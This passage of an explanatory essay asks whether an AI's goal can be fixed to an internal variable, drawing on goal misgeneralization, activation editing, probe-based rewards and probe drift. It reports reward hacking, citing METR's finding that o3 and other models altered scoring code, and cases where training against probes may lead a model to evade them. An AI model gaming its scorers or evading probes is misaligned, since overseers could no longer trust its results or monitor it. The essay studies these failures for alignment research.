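A robot can't observe what happens to the same strawberry both with and without an action. It can instead choose at random which strawberries to act on, so that no hidden cause influences both the choice and the outcome, and then compare the two groups to estimate the action's average effect. If the effect is half as large as the ordinary variation between strawberries (one standard deviation), the robot needs about 128 trials with the action and 128 without it to get a standard error one quarter the size of the effect.

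The robot's actions can also change several variables at once. Squeezing a strawberry changes both its shape and its position. Pushing the box moves the strawberry inside at almost the same moment, and Resani and Shi's method can identify which object was affected first only if the camera is fast enough to record one moving before the other. Random trials show what an action causes, but the theory also requires the action to alter only one variable, which random trials don't guarantee.

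Actions can still give a network a reason to separate the object from its appearance. Brodjian and colleagues explain this with the *causal state*, the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as possible. Two histories $x$ and $x'$ share a causal state if they lead to the same predictions whatever happens next:

$$P(o_{\text{future}} \mid x, u) = P(o_{\text{future}} \mid x', u) \quad \text{for every future input } u$$

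If the only future inputs are camera movements, a strawberry and a copy that looks identical from every angle belong to the same causal state, and a network can represent them identically and still predict perfectly. They belong to different states if the future inputs might also include cutting with a knife.

Brodjian and colleagues tested the principle in a version of Rayworld with only eight brightness values. They made the network produce a summary of the discs before it received the angle for drawing the next frame. The Edit Index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for one of the two methods that use probes, and from −0.07 to +0.42 for the other. The gain disappeared when the part that drew the frame had access to the whole history, because the network no longer had to put everything in the summary.

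They varied only the viewpoint, and nobody has shown that handling objects separates fruit from copies in the same way. The theory predicts that it should, provided the robot sometimes meets convincing copies, cuts or squeezes them, and has to predict what it will see and feel. The last condition is important because Tan and colleagues' networks represented stiffness only when they had to predict touch.

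## Whether an agent's goal follows the variable, and keeps following it

A variable that passes all these tests affects what an AI does only if the AI's plans depend on it. It must also stay accurate when the AI is trying to turn it on, and keep the same meaning as the AI learns.

### A coin at the end of the level

An agent can do well throughout training and still have learned to pursue the wrong thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a later version of the test, *CoinRun*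 (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline, so it probably picked up most of those coins because they were in its way.

A little more variety in training fixed this. Langosco and colleagues got much better results when they placed the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to seek them anywhere. This is encouraging for Turner's diamond proposal, which relies on well-chosen training scenes. But the experimenters already knew which correlate to separate from the coin. In another test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Nothing in its training had settled whether the colour or the shape mattered, and it went to the gem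 89% of the time.

The CoinRun agent's actor, which chose moves, and its critic, which predicted reward, learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor learned to move right, and the critic learned to value a location. Designers who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have been wrong about what the actor was doing.

### Moving the cheese inside a network

Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside a similar agent. It had been trained to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. In new mazes it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Predictions based on three distances in the maze were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict its choice even after they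 accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby set off the pursuit.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly maps the maze. In 11 of them, the activations were high where the cheese was. When Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' activations with ones from a maze with the cheese in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split changed in 40% of cases. With activations from a maze that had the cheese in the same place, it changed in 11%. When they set just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, the agent often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

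They measured this control with the typical probability of each correct step along the direct path to the chosen square. If the path has $n$ steps with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the measure is

$$(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

In small mazes, the probability of a correct step averaged 0.647 when one channel was edited and 0.695 when all 11 were. Because these are probabilities per step, an agent at 0.695 would complete a ten-step path without a detour only about 2.6% of the time, though it might still arrive by a longer route. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese.

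The edited agent behaved as if the cheese were in a new place, so the edit was closer to giving it a false belief about the cheese than to giving it a new goal. Retargeting the search, as Wentworth proposed, would change what the agent was looking for and leave its map of the maze alone.

### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game without a built-in world model or planner. They trained probes to read, for each square, which direction the agent would next enter it from and which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these plans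 improved when the agent had extra time before moving.

To find out whether the agent used the plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally took the short one. They added the probes' directions to its activations so that it would represent the long route as its plan. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route:

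| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random probes did surprisingly well, although their results varied a lot from one to the next. The trained probes still beat them in every case.

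Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that a network of the same kind stores its plan in individual channels, so researchers can read it without a probe. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. When they tried to change the agent's next move, editing the channels for box movements worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for editing probe directions. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Their highest figure, 99.7%, comes from channels that hold the next action just before the network outputs it, so it is less impressive than it looks.

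In these experiments the edits changed a route or a move, but the agent still aimed to get boxes onto targets. Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out how the network forms its plan. It extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and cuts off paths that hit an obstacle. A few channels mark where the targets are. If editing those channels made the agent push boxes to squares the researchers chose, that would be much closer to retargeting a search.

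### Redirecting robots

Work on vision-language-action models began with simpler properties. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) describes changing a robot's speed and the height of its movements by activating neurons associated with words such as "slow" and "up". *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) combines a linear probe with a small correction to the activations, and *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adjusts the strength of the correction as the robot moves.

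*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) goes further and changes which object a robot picks up. It compares sparse autoencoders, whose features are single directions, with a method whose features are small groups of directions. Groups suit quantities such as the position of a gripper, which a sparse autoencoder tends to split among several features. The researchers ran 60 trials for each method, using three pairs of objects (apple and banana, bowl and cable, mouse and towel). They told the robot to put one object of a pair in a basket, then edited two or three features of the noun in the instruction to redirect it to the other. With grouped features, the robot went for the other object every time and got it into the basket in 93.3% of trials. With a sparse autoencoder, the figures were 88.3% and 75.0%.

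The researchers could also redirect the robot's first movements by editing its representation of the image or of the position it was about to reach for. Editing the noun changes what the robot looks for, whereas editing the image representation makes it see the objects in the wrong places, much like the edit to the maze agent. An AI redirected by editing its image representation would still have the original object as its goal.

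The noun edit is the best evidence so far that people can choose a robot's target by changing its internals. But it shows little about look-alikes, because apples and bananas are easy to tell apart. A robot redirected to "strawberry" would look for whatever its controller links to that word, which for some controllers could include a photograph, as it did with the detergent.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* also used a feature to choose training data, as Turner suggests. The feature was active when a robot recovered from a failed grasp. The researchers stopped a model from learning from the 1.38% of its training data in which the feature was most active. When someone then closed the gripper too early, the robot took at least four times as long to reopen it, but it still completed all 20 ordinary trials.

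Designers who write the planner by hand can set its target directly, but the planner also needs good predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner a perfect simulator of the cart and pole, then added noise to the simulator's predictions. A probe could still read the current state perfectly, but the planner's reward fell. Similarly, a variable could perfectly track whether a real strawberry is present now, while the planner fails to predict which actions would lead to one.

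### Following the variable into its mistakes

An agent that pursues the variable will also pursue the variable's errors. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes agents whose learned representation acts as an internal reward, so that they seek states that resemble the goal in that representation. When researchers started such an agent near its goal, it went to the closest region that resembled the goal, even if a shorter path led straight to the real one. Agents that reached the goal often made the same detour. In the pedestal example, such an AI would visit the plastic strawberries first.

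An agent that can create new things has a harder problem, because the input that a detector scores highest may be unlike anything it learned from. Take a unit that adds up two properties of an image, redness $r$ and speckling $c$:

$$s = 0.6\,r + 0.8\,c$$

A strawberry with redness $r = 8$ and speckling $c = 3$ scores 7.2, a tomato with $r = 8$ and $c = 0$ scores 4.8, and a lemon with $r = 0$ and $c = 2$ scores 1.6. With a threshold of 6, the unit sorts all three correctly. Among all images whose overall strength $\sqrt{r^2 + c^2}$ is at most 10, the highest-scoring one has $r = 6$ and $c = 8$, and it scores 10. This image is less red than the tomato and nearly three times as speckled as the strawberry. The unit gives speckling more weight because speckling separates strawberries from tomatoes, and the highest-scoring image exaggerates whatever the unit uses to tell things apart.

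A real network responds to thousands of properties, which leaves far more room for such exaggeration. When researchers repeatedly adjust an image to raise one unit's activation, they usually get strange textures unless they also require the image to look natural. These images activate the unit strongly, even though few would fool a person and none is a real fruit. As in Arbital's toy problem, the problem might not appear until the AI gained new ways to act, such as manufacturing objects.

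Combining the variable with more evidence would help if that evidence failed in different cases from the variable. But the combined formula still has a maximum, and Turner's objection to a judge's verdict applies to it too.

### Training with probes as rewards

Researchers have begun to test how far this happens in language models by using probes as rewards. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false claims by Google's language model Gemma-3-12B. They had a stronger model with web search check Gemma's claims, and trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma could keep it, retract it or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and those scores supplied most of the reward. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma couldn't increase its reward by changing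 how it represented its own text.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place, 13 from the corrections themselves, and 35 from inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing, which led it to make fewer false claims afterwards. With the same monitoring and insertions, the original model made roughly 31% fewer false claims than it did without them. Training on the probes and picking the best of 32 attempts at each correction therefore account for about half of the improvement.

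Prasad and colleagues looked for signs that Gemma had learned to evade the probes instead. It made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), and the probes used for the reward still worked on the trained model's activations. They conclude that learning the behaviour was easier for Gemma than evading the probes, but say that further optimisation might change this.

One weakness of their test is that the same model labelled the training data and graded the results, with much the same instructions. Prasad and colleagues checked many of its decisions by hand, but if it regularly accepted some kind of false claim, the probes could have learned to accept it too, and the final score would hardly have revealed the error. This matters for strawberries because, in the pedestal example, the labeller who accepts plastic strawberries as real would both train the probe and count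 the strawberries.

These results are also encouraging for people who want to read the model's activations. Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma write 256 corrections for each false claim, then chose the best one using either the probes or Gemma's own written grades. The probes did almost 15 percentage points better, so Gemma's activations held information about the corrections that its grades didn't express.

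Other attempts have failed. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a fixed probe that stopped flagging harmful answers as training went on, although harmful and harmless answers remained easy to separate inside the model. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines training that makes a model's state more similar to what a probe can reconstruct. This made the model more readable by removing the content that the probe couldn't recover. New probes couldn't find that content either.

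How training uses the probe seems to matter. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), earlier work found that a probe made before training stays largely reliable, even if its score affects the training, as long as no gradient passes through it. A gradient specifies how to change each number in the network. If it passes through the probe, training directly adjusts the activations that the probe reads. If the probe supplies only a score, training has to find behaviour that raises the score, and honest behaviour may be the easiest to find. This argument is about what training finds first, so it gets weaker as the search gets longer.

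An accurate probe can also fail as a reward if its scores vary too little. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes training a model to write useful practice tasks, with a probe to estimate how useful each task is. Some probes classified examples well but gave nearly the same score to everything the model was writing at the time, which provided almost no training signal.

Language models have already exploited gaps between a task and the measure used to score it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 and other leading models had cheated on some of its tasks, for example by changing the code that scored their work. Those models exploited an external scorer rather than a variable inside the model, but their cheating is still a reason to suspect that a more capable AI would exploit errors in an internal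 measure.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

So far the variable has stayed where the designers found it. An AI that keeps learning may replace the model that contains it. An early proposal for this case comes from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, who asks how to carry a utility function $U$ from an old model to a new one. His method looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state $s$ is then the average utility of the old states it corresponds to:

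$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U(s')$$

The method chooses $\phi$ by comparing how the two models behave. Each has a finite number of states, a table $T^x$ of how action $x$ changes the state, and a table $A$ of what the sensors show in each state. Let subscript 0 stand for the old model and 1 for the new one, and let $\psi$ be a second map that goes from old states to new ones. If the maps are good, either model can stand in for the other. Someone could translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back and get the right answer. De Blanc therefore picks the two maps that minimise

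$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\Vert\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\Vert\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\Vert\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\Vert\, A_1 \psi)$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the second set of probabilities predicts the first.

In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's map matches the ends to the ends and splits the new middle square almost equally between the two old middle ones. The table shows the utilities for his agent, and for an agent that wanted to stand on the second square from the left:

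| Original goal | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second square from the left | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is what most people would want. The second row is harder to judge, because the original goal gives no basis for valuing the middle square at half as much as the second. That number comes from choices built into the method, such as giving every state equal weight however rarely the agent visits it. The search for the best maps also stopped at several different answers, depending on where it started, and de Blanc kept the best from ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models.

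The method also can't supply a distinction that the old model lacked. Suppose the old model has two states, "strawberry" and "empty", and the new one distinguishes fruit, plastic copy and empty. If fruit and plastic produce the same sensor readings, and no action in either model separates them, the method matches both to the old "strawberry" state and gives plastic full utility. It would do better if the old model already predicted that a strawberry goes mouldy, because the plastic copy would then fit the old state badly.

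### Whether probes survive further training

Neural networks rarely change their models as cleanly as de Blanc's agent does. Training slightly shifts millions of parameters, which may turn the direction that represents a property. If it turns by an angle $\theta$, a probe fixed on the old direction picks up only a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the original signal. Suppose the probe starts at 99.9% accuracy and random variation is the same in every direction. Its accuracy would fall to about 94% after a turn of 60 degrees, about 70% after 80 degrees, and 50%, the level of chance, after 90 degrees.

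Probes vary in how well they keep working as a model is trained further. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) reports a probe that predicts whether a language model will fill in a value correctly when it uses a software tool. At the next saved stage of training, the probe still scored 0.982, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes carried over to distilled models, which learn by imitating other models, even though the directions they read had rotated. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports probes that fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. Undoing a rotation recovered only about half of what had changed, and the rest required a more general correction.

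How much a direction drifts during training can also depend on its layer in the network. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) examined a direction that separates reasoning from recalling facts, before and after GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The direction was stable in the early layers and drifted in the middle and late ones. This is a problem for designers because V-JEPA 2's early layers didn't distinguish possible events from impossible ones, and a strawberry variable that covers hidden fruit might also first appear in later layers.

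When training changes the direction a probe relies on, the information usually remains in the model. *Honesty Is a Race* cites a finding that GRPO rotated probes' directions, but probes refitted after training stayed accurate. It also cites experiments on models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. In those models, a refitted probe for that kind of task still separated cheating from honest code, but refitted probes for deception in general did much worse. If this holds for objects, a probe for plastic strawberries might be easier to maintain than one for fakes of every kind.

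A direction has to be more accurate to serve as a goal than to serve as a classifier. In the example above, the old probe is still right 94% of the time after the strawberry direction turns by 60 degrees. But an agent that raises the old probe's score in the most direct way moves the activations by only 0.5 along the new strawberry direction for every 0.87 along an unrelated direction that used to go with strawberries.

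Other changes hurt a classifier more than a goal. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the fixed probe failed because the activations for harmful answers had moved across its boundary. Suppose strawberries score 4, an empty pedestal scores 0 and the boundary is 2. If further training lowers every score by 3, the probe no longer detects strawberries, but an agent that prefers higher scores still ranks the strawberry above the empty pedestal. An agent told to get the score above 2 would have to find something that scores higher than an ordinary strawberry.

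Designers could avoid drift by keeping a frozen version of the old model and its probe, as Prasad and colleagues did. But the frozen version would not learn about imitations of strawberries that appeared later, while the AI it was used to evaluate would. If designers update the model instead, someone has to refit the probe after each update, using labelled scenes that include the new imitations.
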